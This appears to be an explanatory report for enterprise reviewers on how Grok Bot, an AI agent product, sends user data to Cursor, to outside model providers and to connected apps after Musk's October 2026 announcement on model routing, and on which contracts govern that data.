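# User Data and Enterprise Controls When Grok Bot Sends Work to Outside AI Providers

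## What Grok Bot is and what Musk announced in October 2026

Grok Bot is an AI agent product from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, which now also uses the name SpaceXSI on its pages. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan work and carry it out with tools such as a web browser. SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026 and opened it to large companies on 3 September. Users create one or more "Bots", give each a job such as sorting an inbox or processing invoices, and message them much as they would a colleague.

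On 7 October 2026 Musk announced that Grok Bot would send each task to the AI model best suited to it, including models from rival companies. An organisation whose staff use Grok Bot could therefore have its text and files sent to those companies, because the company that runs a model receives the material it works on. Musk did not say how the software would choose a model, when the change would start, what terms would cover the data or who would pay. SpaceXAI has since covered some of these points in its documentation.

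### What a Bot is

Grok Bot has a hosted computer behind its chat window. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot*, the official overview last updated on 19 November 2026, describes it as "a persistent cloud computer with a browser, filesystem, and terminal". The terminal accepts typed commands, so a Bot can run programs as well as click through websites. Because the computer is persistent, files and logins stay in place from one task to the next.

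The cloud computer keeps running when the user is away. According to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, updated on 12 November 2026, closing the app, laptop or phone does not stop a task in progress or a routine. A routine is a workflow that a Bot runs on a schedule or, where the product supports it, after an event. A Bot can also run commands on the user's desktop, but only if the user allows it.

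Users can connect a Bot to apps such as Slack, Notion or Google Drive through ready-made connectors. For services without a connector, the Bot can sign in to the website in its browser. *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), SpaceXAI's launch post, describes a sales Bot at the company that updates customer records with notes from call transcripts, and an operations Bot that processes invoices sent to Gmail. Much of this work is unsupervised. One SpaceXAI salesperson says in the post that a Bot repeats a workflow "without me verifying and reviewing".

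Between tasks, a Bot also retains stable preferences, context about its role and summaries of earlier work, according to SpaceXSI's FAQ. Each Bot has its own conversations, but all of a user's Bots share a few facts about the user, such as name and time zone.

SpaceXAI's pages conflict on whether a user's Bots share a computer, which matters to security reviewers. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), the release post of 3 September, says each Bot runs "on its own computer in the cloud". According to the FAQ of 12 November, all of a user's Bots share one computer, including its files, browser sessions and logins, and customers should not treat separate Bots as a security boundary. The August launch post also described a shared computer, so the September wording is probably imprecise, and the FAQ is the text to rely on. Different users get separate environments, according to the Enterprise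 post.

### Who makes it, who runs it and who sells it

SpaceX, SpaceXAI and Anysphere are the three businesses behind Grok Bot. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had acquired xAI, which became SpaceXAI (SpaceXSI, 2026, news index). Anysphere makes the coding product Cursor. 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor in June.

The company's own pages are less clear about that second purchase. The news index has no entry for it, and the closest thing to confirmation there is a summary dated 22 September that refers to "the combined SpaceXSI and Cursor support operation". This is good evidence that the two businesses now run some functions together, but it does not show which legal entity owns which, or which signs customer contracts.

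SpaceXAI makes Grok Bot, but customers reach it through Cursor and sign in with a Cursor account. That account's settings control the training opt-out, and Cursor's terms govern how long the service keeps data after a user deletes a Bot, as SpaceXAI states in the November FAQ. Grok Bot is also a different app from Grok, the company's chatbot, so a reviewer's approval of Grok for office use does not cover Grok Bot.

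Since 12 October, new customers start on The X Subscription, a single plan covering Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium. Its Premium, Super and Ultra levels include Grok Bot, as do older Cursor plans. On a self-serve Cursor Teams plan, every member has Grok Bot without having to ask an administrator, according to the same FAQ, so an organisation on that plan may already have users. On Cursor Enterprise, an administrator has to enable the product first, and the customer deals with a Cursor account team.

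### From beta to shared Bots

Most of the dates below come from SpaceXSI's news index.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | SpaceX announces that it has acquired xAI |
| 6 May | SpaceXAI announces an agreement giving Anthropic access to its Colossus 1 data centre |
| June | SpaceXAI acquires Cursor, according to 9to5Mac |
| 11 August | Grok Bot launches in beta for subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium |
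| 26 August | SpaceXAI extends it to SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and all Cursor Teams plans |
| 3 September | Enterprise release, with access, network and audit controls |
| 28 September | Team Bots: one Bot, with its files and apps, that a whole team shares |
| 7 October | Musk's post about outside models |
| 12 October | The X Subscription goes on sale |
| 12 November | Date of the FAQ that describes how Grok Bot picks models |

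In less than seven weeks, Grok Bot went from a beta for the most expensive plans to Bots that whole teams share. SpaceXSI's news index has an entry for each of those releases, but a copy from early November has none for the change in models, so customers who followed only that page would not have learned of the change.

### What Musk wrote

The main source for the announcement is a short post by Musk on X, which *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces in full. Musk wrote, "Going forward, @SpaceX will use the best back end model for any given task", and gave as examples "Claude Opus 5.5, MidJourney, Suno and other leading APIs". An API is the connection through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The post ended, "Whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome."

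송 (2026), in *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*, notes that the sites Teslanorth and tbreak dated the post differently, Teslanorth to 11:46 p.m. on 6 October and tbreak to 7 October. The dates can both be right if Teslanorth used Californian time, because the post would then have gone up at 6:46 a.m. on 7 October in Universal Time.

Musk was describing model routing, in which software chooses which AI model handles each request. The model that answers a request is the serving model, and the company that runs it is the model provider. The provider receives the prompt, which is everything the software sends to the model for that request. Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI. Midjourney generates images, and Suno generates music. As Musk described it, a Bot preparing a product launch could send the briefing to Anthropic and the image request to Midjourney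 without the user choosing either one.

According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an audit of the coverage on a machine-run website, Musk then added a follow-up that distinguished simple questions from complex ones and named no company. 송 cites a matching account from Daily Beirut, in which simple questions go to a small, fast model and complex ones to a larger one. This is the closest the public statements come to a routing rule, and it is based only on difficulty. Neither account mentions routing by how sensitive the material is, which a company's data policy would normally address.

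### What the post left out

Musk did not say how Grok Bot would choose a model. Constantin points out that the post did not match tasks to models, and 송 adds that Musk did not confirm whether SpaceXAI's own Grok 4.7 would be among the options. In the November FAQ, SpaceXSI states that Grok Bot uses the model "most likely to deliver the best outcome", that the model can be its own or a third party's, and that the choice can differ from one request to the next. This wording closely follows Musk's and adds no criteria. The FAQ also confirms that users have no model picker and that a team's Cursor model allowlist does not apply.

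The post had no start date beyond "going forward", and the FAQ has none either.

The terms covering the data were missing too, and readers noticed. The post drew more than 4,500 replies, by the count that 송 takes from Teslanorth, and some of them asked what happens to personal information when a Grok Bot conversation passes to a company such as Anthropic. Others asked for a way to opt out. Musk gave no real explanation in response. To answer those questions a reviewer needs three kinds of document or term:

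- A data processing agreement, or DPA, is the contract that sets what a service may do with a customer's personal data.
- A sub-processor is an outside company that handles customers' personal data on behalf of the service they bought. Services usually publish a list of them.
- Zero data retention is an agreement that a model provider does not keep prompts or outputs, usually with exceptions for suspected abuse.

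Musk mentioned none of these. The November FAQ covers one of them, stating that only providers on the sub-processor list can process customers' data. This narrows Musk's open-ended "other leading APIs" to a list that customers can read. The limit can change, however, since SpaceXSI adds that the set of models changes over time.

The last gap concerned price, because outside models can cost more than SpaceXAI's own. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) compared list prices in July: Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, cost $5 per million input tokens (fragments of words), against $2 for Grok 4.5. An older, undated copy of SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions* described extra usage as "billed from model and token cost", so customers would have paid more when a task went to a more expensive model. By 12 November the text had changed, and routing a task to Opus 5.5 no longer changes what the customer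 pays per token. SpaceXAI therefore seems to absorb any difference in price or recover it elsewhere in its plans. Customers cannot tell from the bill whether an outside model was used, because the usage pages record everything as Grok Bot usage.

### "Will use" and "now uses"

Musk wrote in the future tense, but some of the press reported the change as already made. The headline of InternetUA's *Ілон Маск прокачав Grok* (2026) says the bot has already gained access to Midjourney, Claude and Suno, while the article explains that Grok Bot will choose among models from now on. The Stochastic Parrot checked 13 headlines against the source documents and rated seven as supported, five as stretched and one as unsupported. The site is automated, so its tally is at most a rough guide, but the InternetUA headline shows the same kind of overstatement.

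There is evidence that the change took effect immediately for Claude. 송 reports that on the day of the post, Lauren, a member of the Grok Bot team, wrote on X that all Bots run on Opus 5.5. 송 also cites a tbreak report, which in turn cites 9to5Mac, that Opus 5.5 was available in Grok Bot from 7 October. That report is third-hand and adds little. Lauren's statement is stronger evidence because it is in the present tense and comes from someone who works on the product.

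Lauren's statement also differs from Musk's announcement. If every Bot runs on Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model is the default and there is little routing, whereas if the software picks a model for each task, Anthropic receives only some requests. Both statements could be true if Lauren was describing the Bot's main model on that day and other models handle particular jobs. The FAQ of 12 November supports Musk's version and is the only one of the three sources that a customer can cite as official documentation. The difference matters little for a risk assessment, because under either account Anthropic may receive any prompt a Bot sends.

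Lauren added that a Bot can start a separate coding agent in Cursor's cloud, and that this agent can use any model Cursor offers. This is easy to confuse with routing, but it is different. According to a Cursor reply on its support forum, the coding agent runs in the user's own Cursor account and uses the default model from the account's settings unless the user tells the Bot to name another. Users can therefore choose the model for the coding agent's work, although they can't choose the Bot's own model.

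Official documentation of the routing appeared during the autumn. 송 wrote on 8 October that the only public evidence was the posts by Musk and the staff member. Two days later The Stochastic Parrot found an undated Cursor help article that described the routing as current practice, though the newest entry in the product's changelog did not mention Claude. The older copy of the SpaceXAI FAQ mentions Team Bots, which SpaceXAI announced on 28 September, but has no passage on model choice, so the company probably added that passage in October or early November.

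Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore in service by 12 November, and very probably from 7 October. It is less clear which models handled customers' work before then. Constantin's report implies that Grok Bot had run only on SpaceX's own models until the announcement, but an organisation that sent sensitive material to a Bot in August or September should ask Cursor to confirm this.

The evidence for Midjourney and Suno is much weaker. The November FAQ names one outside model, Opus 5.5. Neither Midjourney nor Suno appears in the overview of 19 November, the company's news index or SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* (2026), updated on 13 November. These omissions prove little on their own, because the release notes mostly cover SpaceXAI's API and omit Claude too. 송, again citing tbreak, observes that SpaceXAI has its own image generator, Imagine, but no music model, so Suno at least would have a plausible use.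 As of December 2026, however, there is no confirmation that either service was handling Grok Bot requests. Readers can check the sub-processor list, although an entry there would establish only that a provider may receive data.

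## Tracing where the data in a request goes

Every request to Grok Bot goes to Cursor's servers first. From there, parts of it can go to a model provider, the user's hosted computer and outside apps. The fullest public description of this route is *Grok Bot security*, updated on 23 November 2026 and published by xAI (SpaceXAI's former name, still used on its documentation site). It is the vendor's own account of its design, and customers without an Enterprise plan have few ways to check it.

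### The app and Cursor's servers

The desktop and mobile apps handle only chat, review and approvals, according to xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, the administrators' guide of 12 November. The app passes each user message and any attachments to Cursor's servers, where software applies the team's rules and picks a model.

Cursor keeps much of this material. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, also updated on 23 November, states that Grok Bot "requires data storage" and does not work with Privacy Mode (Legacy), an older Cursor setting. The administrators' guide indicates what Cursor stores by listing what Enterprise customers can have deleted automatically, including conversations, attachments, memories and routines. Those deletion settings are off by default. Enterprise customers also get an analytics page that groups Bot conversations by type of work, so Cursor presumably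 runs software over the text of those conversations.

Besides typed messages, a prompt can include data from files, meetings and email. A Bot can read files on the user's machine if the user permits it, and it can join video meetings and transcribe them. It can also receive email at its own address if an administrator has turned the feature on.

### The hosted computer

A Bot runs on a virtual machine that Cursor operates in the United States. Each user has one, with its own memory and operating-system kernel, so one user's work cannot reach another's. The security page does not name a cloud company that owns the hardware, so reviewers would need to check Cursor's sub-processor list for one.

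Files and browser sessions stay on the machine's disk when it hibernates, when the system updates, and even after an administrator terminates the machine. To empty the disk, the user has to remove files by hand, or an Enterprise administrator has to use a separate delete command.

All of a user's Bots share this machine, so a spreadsheet that one Bot uses for a salary report on Monday is still there for a newsletter Bot to open on Tuesday. The newsletter Bot can also use any website where the first Bot is still signed in. A file goes to a model provider when a Bot opens it, not merely because it is on the disk. If the newsletter Bot opens the spreadsheet, the salary data may go to a different company from the one that received it on Monday.

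Deleting the salary Bot would not help, because files and browser sessions outlast the Bot that created them. According to xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, dated 12 November, a workload that needs its own computer and credentials should have its own Cursor user.

When a user chats privately with a Team Bot that a colleague built, the Bot usually works on the user's own computer, so it can probably access the files there. In Slack channels and group chats, the Bot uses a single computer of its own, so a file from a task in one channel may be available during a task in another. Any files, apps and secrets that the owner adds to the Bot are available in every teammate's chat.

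When a Bot fills in a form or uploads a document on a website, the site's owner also receives that material, under the user's login. A Bot can reach any site by default, but Enterprise administrators can restrict which sites it can reach.

### The model provider

Cursor's servers send each prompt either to SpaceXAI or to an outside provider on the sub-processor list. One task usually takes many requests, because the Bot has to read a page, decide what to do next and then read the result. Language models retain nothing between requests, so agent software normally resends the relevant history each time. SpaceXAI has not published how much history Grok Bot includes. If it follows the usual practice, switching to another provider's model partway through a task gives that provider material the Bot collected before the switch.

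In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, an undated thread on Cursor's support forum, a customer reported usage "bouncing" between a Claude model and a Grok model while a Bot was active. Someone replied that Grok Bot picks both models on the server. The Claude model was Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, so the thread probably predates Musk's October post.

The thread starts from a customer's usage records, so it is better evidence than Constantin's report, which says that only SpaceX's own models were in use until then. An organisation that used Grok Bot in August or September should therefore assume that Anthropic received some of its prompts, unless Cursor can show otherwise.

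Other customers could have discovered the same thing in September, when usage analytics still showed which model served each request, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*.

When Privacy Mode is on, zero data retention applies to model providers. The exact terms are in the contracts and differ by provider.

### What the model receives and what it does not

A prompt contains the user's messages and whatever the Bot has gathered for the task, such as web pages, results from apps and the output of commands. It very probably also contains parts of the Bot's memory, since a stored preference can affect the work only if the model receives it.

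Requests probably also include screenshots. Grok Bot can operate programs through their screens, and its activity log records the number of screenshots from each such session. If those images go to the model, the provider receives everything visible in them, such as the names of other customers in a side panel.

SpaceXAI has designed Grok Bot to keep several kinds of secret away from the model:

- **Saved passwords.** Users can store logins in Vault, Grok Bot's own password store, or in a connected password manager. Cursor's software fills them into the page, and the model gets only a reference to them. The Bot can still see which logins exist, along with the user's saved contact details.
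- **Values typed in a Secure Form.** This is a form that the Bot shows when it needs a password or similar detail. The value goes into the web page without passing through the model.
- **API keys and similar secrets.** Users enter these on a masked card in the chat, which keeps them out of the transcript.
- **Connector tokens.** A token is a digital key that lets software use an account without its password. Cursor stores the tokens on its own servers, and they never reach the hosted computer.

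These measures protect the credentials for an account, but not the data inside it. Once a Bot has signed in to a payroll system, the model can receive any salary that the Bot opens. The measures also depend on users storing secrets in the right place. A password that someone types into ordinary chat goes to the provider with the rest of the message. A password in a text file could also reach the provider if a Bot opens the file.

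Payment cards are an exception, and the documentation on them has changed twice since September, when Bots handed payment steps to the user, according to Cursor. The administrators' guide and the FAQ of 12 November both describe Bots filling in saved cards without seeing the values. According to both pages updated on 23 November, a Bot in a Grok Bot app chat can see the number and security code of a card saved in Vault, so that it can type them at checkout.

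The latest change may correct the text rather than reflect a change in the product. If so, Bots could already see card numbers, and the documentation was wrong to rule this out. Either way, the newer pages are the ones to rely on, and the serving model's provider probably receives the card details. Users can avoid this by not saving cards in Vault. This also gives them a chance to approve each payment, because saved cards are filled in at checkout without a request for approval.

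### Connected apps

Grok Bot's connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI software to other services. Cursor's servers connect to the outside app, bypassing the hosted computer. Cursor adds the access token and sends the request, and the app's result goes into the next prompt. The app's owner therefore receives the search terms and anything the Bot writes to the app, while Cursor and the model provider both receive the result.

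Some connectors also contact Merge, a company that sells ready-made links between business applications. xAI's security page lists the internet hosts that each connector contacts, so that administrators can permit them. The entries for QuickBooks Online, Workday, WhatsApp Business and Zoho's products all include a Merge host. The page does not explain what Merge does with the requests or whether it stores anything, but the records themselves probably pass through Merge, since the connectors send requests there. These apps hold accounts, staff records and customer lists, so a reviewer should ask Cursor about Merge before allowing any of them.

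### Auto Review

Before a Bot acts, a separate model called Auto Review checks the proposed action and can let it run, ask the user or refuse it. Auto Review covers commands, app calls, use of the computer's screen, changes to routines and handing work to other agents. The security page describes a check on "risky" actions, whereas the users' guide describes a check on every action, with most running without asking the user.

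xAI confirms in its users' guide that Auto Review takes the user's own messages into account, and it presumably also receives the details of the action it reviews. If a Bot is about to email a customer, the text of the email probably goes to the reviewing model. SpaceXAI calls that model "independent", which appears to mean separate from the model doing the work. Nowhere on its pages does SpaceXAI name the company that runs the reviewing model or say whether the data is kept, so a task may involve a second provider that the customer cannot identify.

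Auto Review also does little to keep data from the main model provider. It can stop a Bot from fetching customer records, but once the Bot has them, they go into a prompt without another Auto Review check. Inference hooks, an Enterprise feature, check the prompts.

### Coding work on separate machines

A Bot can start coding agents, called Cloud Agents, in Cursor's cloud. They run on computers separate from the Bot's own. This delegation is on by default, but administrators can turn it off. A Cloud Agent would need the Bot's instructions and the relevant code. SpaceXAI does not document whether the Bot sends anything else, such as customer data from earlier in the conversation.

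Users can choose the main model for this work, but that does not limit the work to one provider. According to a reply in *Web agents consume both Cursor models and other models spending*, another Cursor forum thread, an agent running Grok 4.6 can start helper agents on other models to do parts of a task. A run usually involves more than one model, but the usage page showed a single label for the whole run, according to a reply in *Using Grok 4.5 on Cloud Agent uses Claude 4.5 Sonnet credits*, a thread from July 2026. A company that picked Grok for its source code could therefore have sent some of that code to Anthropic without intending to, and the label might not have shown it.

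### An example: a product launch pack

Suppose a marketing manager asks a Bot for a launch pack with an announcement, a header image and 20 seconds of music. The announcement should reflect what customers have asked for in comments stored in Zoho CRM, a customer database. The manager also attaches a confidential product brief.

Cursor's servers receive the message and the brief and send a prompt to a text model, which returns a request to search Zoho. Cursor runs the search with the stored token, probably through Merge, and puts the results into the next prompt. If the search returns 300 records with names, email addresses and sales notes, the provider may receive all 300, even though the announcement quotes only two customers. Searching for comments alone would limit the exposure more than anything the manager does later.

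The Bot then saves the records in a spreadsheet on the hosted computer. The text model writes the announcement, then a description of the image and another of the music. Each description goes to whichever service produces the image or music. Auto Review checks actions along the way. The spreadsheet stays on the disk after the pack is finished, and the manager's other Bots can open it.

The table below shows who receives what data. "Documented" means SpaceXAI's or Cursor's pages support the answer, and "inferred" means the answer follows from the design but no page confirms it. Zoho has no column because it already holds the records. The text provider is SpaceXAI or Anthropic, depending on which model serves the request. The Midjourney and Suno columns apply only if Grok Bot uses those services, which is unconfirmed.

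| Data | Cursor | Text provider | Auto Review's provider | Merge | Midjourney | Suno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's message | Yes, documented | Yes, documented | Yes, documented | No, inferred | Unknown | Unknown |
| Product brief | Yes, documented | Yes, inferred | Unknown | No, inferred | Unknown | Unknown |
| Customer records | Yes, documented | Yes, documented | Unknown | Yes, inferred | Unknown | Unknown |
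| Bot's memory of the manager | Yes, documented | Yes, inferred | Unknown | No, inferred | Unknown | Unknown |
| Finished announcement | Yes, documented | Yes, documented | Unknown | No, inferred | Unknown | Unknown |
| Image description | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | Unknown | No, inferred | Yes, inferred | No, inferred |
| Music description | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | Unknown | No, inferred | No, inferred | Yes, inferred |
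| Zoho access token | Yes, documented | No, documented | No, inferred | Unknown | No, inferred | No, inferred |

The token's entry for Merge is listed as unknown because SpaceXAI says connector tokens stay on Cursor's servers, but Merge may need some form of authorisation to pass requests to Zoho.

### What an image or music service would receive

SpaceXAI has not published what Grok Bot sends to an image or music service. The nearest evidence concerns SpaceXAI's own image model, which other companies can use through the internet services firm Cloudflare. Cloudflare's developer page, *Grok Imagine Image*, describes a request with a text prompt, optional reference images and settings such as the shape of the picture. The sample request contains one sentence about a puppy and no conversation history.

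If Midjourney's connection works similarly, Midjourney would receive a short description and any pictures the Bot attaches, and would not receive the customer records. But this comparison is weak evidence about Midjourney, which is a different company's product, and even weaker evidence about a music service such as Suno.

A short prompt can also reveal confidential information. The text model writes the prompt after reading the brief and the records, and nothing in the published design removes names or dates before the prompt is sent. A request for "a cheerful banner for the March launch" at a named hospital would reveal a customer and a launch month. Song lyrics based on customer comments could repeat those comments almost word for word, and a reference image might show an unannounced product.

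A second possible route is through the browser. A Bot can use websites as the signed-in user, so it could open Midjourney or Suno and type the request there. The data would leave the hosted computer as ordinary web traffic, under the user's own account with that service, and Cursor's agreements with model providers probably would not cover it. A reviewer whose staff want images or music from Grok Bot should ask Cursor which route the Bot takes and ask to see a sample of what it sends.

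## Reading the contracts: which providers, what they keep, what they train on

A business that uses Grok Bot on a Cursor plan contracts with Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* (copy from 12 November 2026) takes effect when the customer first uses the service or when its first order form starts, whichever comes first. A team can therefore accept it without signing anything.

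Anysphere lists SpaceXAI LLC in that agreement as one of its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Affiliates can enforce several clauses against the customer, including the limits on liability, but they take on no duties to the customer. A customer that wants a promise from SpaceXAI itself, for example about training, would have to negotiate one.

The table lists the documents a reviewer needs. If a business customer's documents conflict, the order form prevails over the DPA, and the DPA prevails over the main agreement.

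| Document | Who is bound | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Order form | Anysphere and the customer | Price, plan and any negotiated terms |
| DPA | Anysphere and the customer | Personal data, including the use of sub-processors |
| Master Services Agreement | Anysphere and the customer | Confidentiality, training, ownership and liability |
| Grok Bot Terms | The customer and whichever company provides Grok Bot to it | Actions by Bots, connected apps, meetings and phone calls |
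| Sub-processor list | Anysphere, through the DPA | Companies that may handle customers' personal data |
| Product documentation | Mainly the customer, who must follow it | How the product works at present |
| Privacy Policy | Anysphere, towards individual users | Personal data on individual plans |

Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, in a copy from 24 November, apply once a customer enables or opens Grok Bot. They add the product to the services covered by the customer's existing agreement, without changing the contracting party. They also expand the main agreement's definition of customer data, which covers content that the customer and its users submit, to include content "made available by or for Customer". The wider wording better fits emails and records that a Bot gathers by itself.

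Under the same Terms, the documentation is not a commitment to keep any model, feature or integration available. This weakens much of what SpaceXAI tells customers about data, because its statement that only listed providers can process that data is in the documentation. Anysphere does warrant in the main agreement that the service will perform substantially as documented, and that agreement probably takes precedence over the Grok Bot Terms. A customer could therefore complain if the product departed from the current documentation. The case would be weak if SpaceXAI had changed the documentation first, so the order form is the safest place for a promise about providers.

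### Which data processing agreement applies

Anysphere's DPA covers Grok Bot for customers on Cursor Teams and Enterprise plans. Cursor's help page *Privacy and data* (copy from 23 November) confirms this and adds that the DPA does not apply to individual plans. The DPA therefore does not cover company work that an employee does on a personal subscription.

SpaceXAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), in force since 22 September, is part of its enterprise terms for its API and other business services. A company that already buys Grok models under those terms can't rely on them for Grok Bot bought through Cursor. When a Bot's request goes to a SpaceXAI model, SpaceXAI should be acting as Anysphere's sub-processor, and Anysphere's DPA should govern the data.

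The provider is less certain for a team on The X Subscription, the plan on which new customers now start. The Grok Bot Terms define the provider only as the entity that supplies Grok Bot under the customer's agreement, and customers manage this subscription through Grok's website. Cursor's help page mentions Teams and Enterprise customers but not this plan. If SpaceXAI were the provider and its enterprise terms applied, ordinary office use would probably breach them. SpaceXAI's DPA allows customers to send personal data only through an API that retains nothing, and treats any other route as a material breach, but Grok Bot stores conversations and files. A team on this plan should get the name of its contracting company and the applicable DPA in writing.

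Cursor's *Data Processing Addendum* also has a gap that affects business customers. A copy from February 2026 defines personal data broadly, but its annex lists only the customer's authorised users as people whose data Anysphere processes. That would suit a coding tool, but not a Bot that reads a customer database. In the launch pack example, the 300 records belonged to people who had never used Cursor. The broad definition probably covers them anyway. Since the February copy predates Grok Bot, a reviewer should check whether Anysphere has updated the annex and, if not, ask for an amendment.

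Individual users are covered by Cursor's *Privacy Policy* instead. A copy from 24 November allows Anysphere to share personal data with affiliates, which can use it in ways consistent with the policy. SpaceXAI is one of those affiliates. The policy appears to have become less protective this autumn. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party log of changes to company policies, in October Cursor removed a statement that it did not sell or share personal data for certain kinds of advertising. Business customers have more protection on this point, since the DPA bars Anysphere from selling personal data unless it is de-identified, aggregated or anonymised.

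### Who is on the sub-processor list

Cursor publishes its sub-processor list on its trust portal, the website where it offers security reports. The DPA incorporates the list by reference, so the live web page determines which companies may receive personal data. A reviewer should save a dated copy, because Cursor can change the page without amending the contract.

Anthropic is very probably on the provider list, since the November FAQ names Opus 5.5 and limits outside models to listed providers. In *Cursor*, a blog post about the company's security page, Willison (2025) had already found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Gemini and xAI among the model services Cursor listed in May 2025. An August 2026 copy of Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory named the same four companies or models. The one doubt is which company receives a given Claude prompt, because Amazon and Google also sell access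 to Claude on their own clouds.

There is no such evidence for Midjourney or Suno, which are not named in the Grok Bot Terms, the DPA, the Master Services Agreement or Cursor's help page on privacy. None of these documents is the list itself, so either provider could still be on it, but a reviewer should treat both as unapproved until their names appear there.

If they appear, each entry should show what service the company provides and where it operates. A reviewer should also check that the stated purpose covers Grok Bot, because an entry for another Cursor feature would not show that Bots use the provider. Merge, which handles several of the connectors, should also be listed if it processes personal data.

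The set of providers has already changed once since the acquisition. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Cursor's help page still named OpenAI as an example of a model provider on 23 November, so the help pages are not a reliable substitute for the list.

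### How much notice customers get, and what an objection achieves

Anysphere gives notice of a new sub-processor by updating the list at least 30 business days (about six weeks) before the change. The DPA does not require an email, so a customer that never checks the page may miss the notice.

During that period the customer can object on reasonable, documented grounds that concern the confidentiality or security of personal data, or the sub-processor's compliance with privacy law. Anysphere then has to make commercially reasonable efforts to address the concern, perhaps by proposing another company or adding safeguards. If the two sides have not agreed within 30 days of the objection, the customer can terminate the affected part of the service and recover prepaid fees for the unused period.

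The affected part of the service may well be all of Grok Bot. Users cannot direct requests away from a particular model, so Anysphere may have no practical way to exclude one provider for one customer. The right to object therefore mostly lets a customer cancel and receive a partial refund.

In urgent circumstances, such as a security incident or a service disruption, Anysphere can make the change first and announce it within ten business days. A plan to offer better image generation does not seem to qualify as urgent.

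The notice period can also be used to check Musk's announcement. If Cursor first listed Midjourney or Suno on 7 October, the day of the post, the 30 business days would have ended around 18 November, or slightly later allowing for US public holidays. Unless Cursor listed them earlier or used the urgent exception, it could not properly have sent them personal data from DPA customers before then. Anthropic was probably already on the list, which would explain how Claude could start work at once.

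These rules protect only personal data. For a confidential product brief that identifies no one, the customer has to rely on the main agreement, which treats customer data as confidential information. That agreement lets Anysphere disclose such information to its own and its affiliates' staff, consultants and agents if they need it for the work and have a duty of confidentiality. The clause doesn't mention model providers. The documentation indicates that the sub-processor list limits who receives any customer data, personal or not, but a company whose main worry is trade secrets should ask Anysphere to confirm this.

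### What Privacy Mode promises

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, in a copy from June 2026, states that with Privacy Mode on, neither Cursor nor the model providers will train on customer data. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* recorded the same promise in September. With the setting off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editor actions and use them to train its models.

The user or the team's administrator decides whether Privacy Mode is on, and Cursor's servers apply it. It is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. xAI states in its security documentation of 23 November that the team's Privacy Mode governs a member's use of Grok Bot and that customer data is not used for training when it is on.

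Cursor is less direct on its own help page. When asked whether Privacy Mode prevents xAI from training on Grok Bot data, Cursor says the setting protects code in the Cursor editor and that Grok Bot is a "separate product surface with its own data flows", then refers the reader to other pages. On the same page, Cursor says plainly that Privacy Mode applies to Grok 4.5, so it can answer clearly when it wants to. The vague reply may just be poor drafting, but xAI is the company with the most obvious use for the data.

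For business customers, the Master Services Agreement is the better source. Anysphere promises there not to train on customer data or outputs, and not to let any third party do so, unless the customer explicitly agrees. The contract outranks a help page, and the promise doesn't depend on the words "Privacy Mode". Two points still need a written answer:

- **What counts as agreement.** The contract refers customers to the preferences in the product. Anysphere could argue that a team that turned Privacy Mode off had explicitly agreed to training.
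- **Whether SpaceXAI is a third party.** It is a separate company, so it probably is, but it is also an affiliate of Anysphere. Naming SpaceXAI in the order form would remove the doubt.

The DPA lets Anysphere use de-identified, aggregated or anonymised data to develop and improve the service. The customer should ask whether that includes training models, and how Anysphere removes names and other identifying details from free text such as emails.

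Individual users have a weaker version of the training promise. Under the Privacy Policy, Anysphere can train on their inputs if they agree, if they report the exchange as feedback, or if the system flags it for a security review. The last exception doesn't require the user's consent, though its stated purpose is to improve detection of rule-breaking. Anysphere promises never to train on content from connected Google apps. However, the policy doesn't cover employer-provided accounts, so a business customer should ask for the Google promise in its own contract.

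### What zero data retention promises

According to xAI's security page, Cursor has zero data retention agreements with its model providers, and Grok Bot relies on those agreements without adding a control of its own.

The promise doesn't cover connected apps, the files on the hosted computer, or Cursor, which stores Grok Bot's conversations. The promise extends to model providers generally, so it should cover the model behind Auto Review if an outside company runs that model, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed this.

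Only Cursor can enforce the agreements, because customers are not parties to them. Customers must instead rely on the DPA, which requires Anysphere to bind each sub-processor to at least the same level of data protection and makes Anysphere liable for the sub-processor's failures. A customer can also audit Anysphere once a year at its own expense, but it cannot audit the provider's servers, so it has to take zero retention largely on trust.

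Cursor now publishes less about these agreements than it did in spring. The May 2026 version of *Privacy and Data Governance*, Cursor's guide for business customers, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Vertex AI and xAI as companies bound to zero retention. The 15 November version names no companies and instead refers to "most models" and lists exceptions. The agreement with xAI dates from before SpaceX acquired Cursor, so customers should ask whether it is still in force and whether it covers Grok Bot.

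#### Flagged material

Providers can run automatic checks for abuse and keep whatever the checks flag. xAI confirms on its security page that this applies to Grok Bot, and Cursor adds in its privacy overview that each provider deletes flagged data under its own retention policy.

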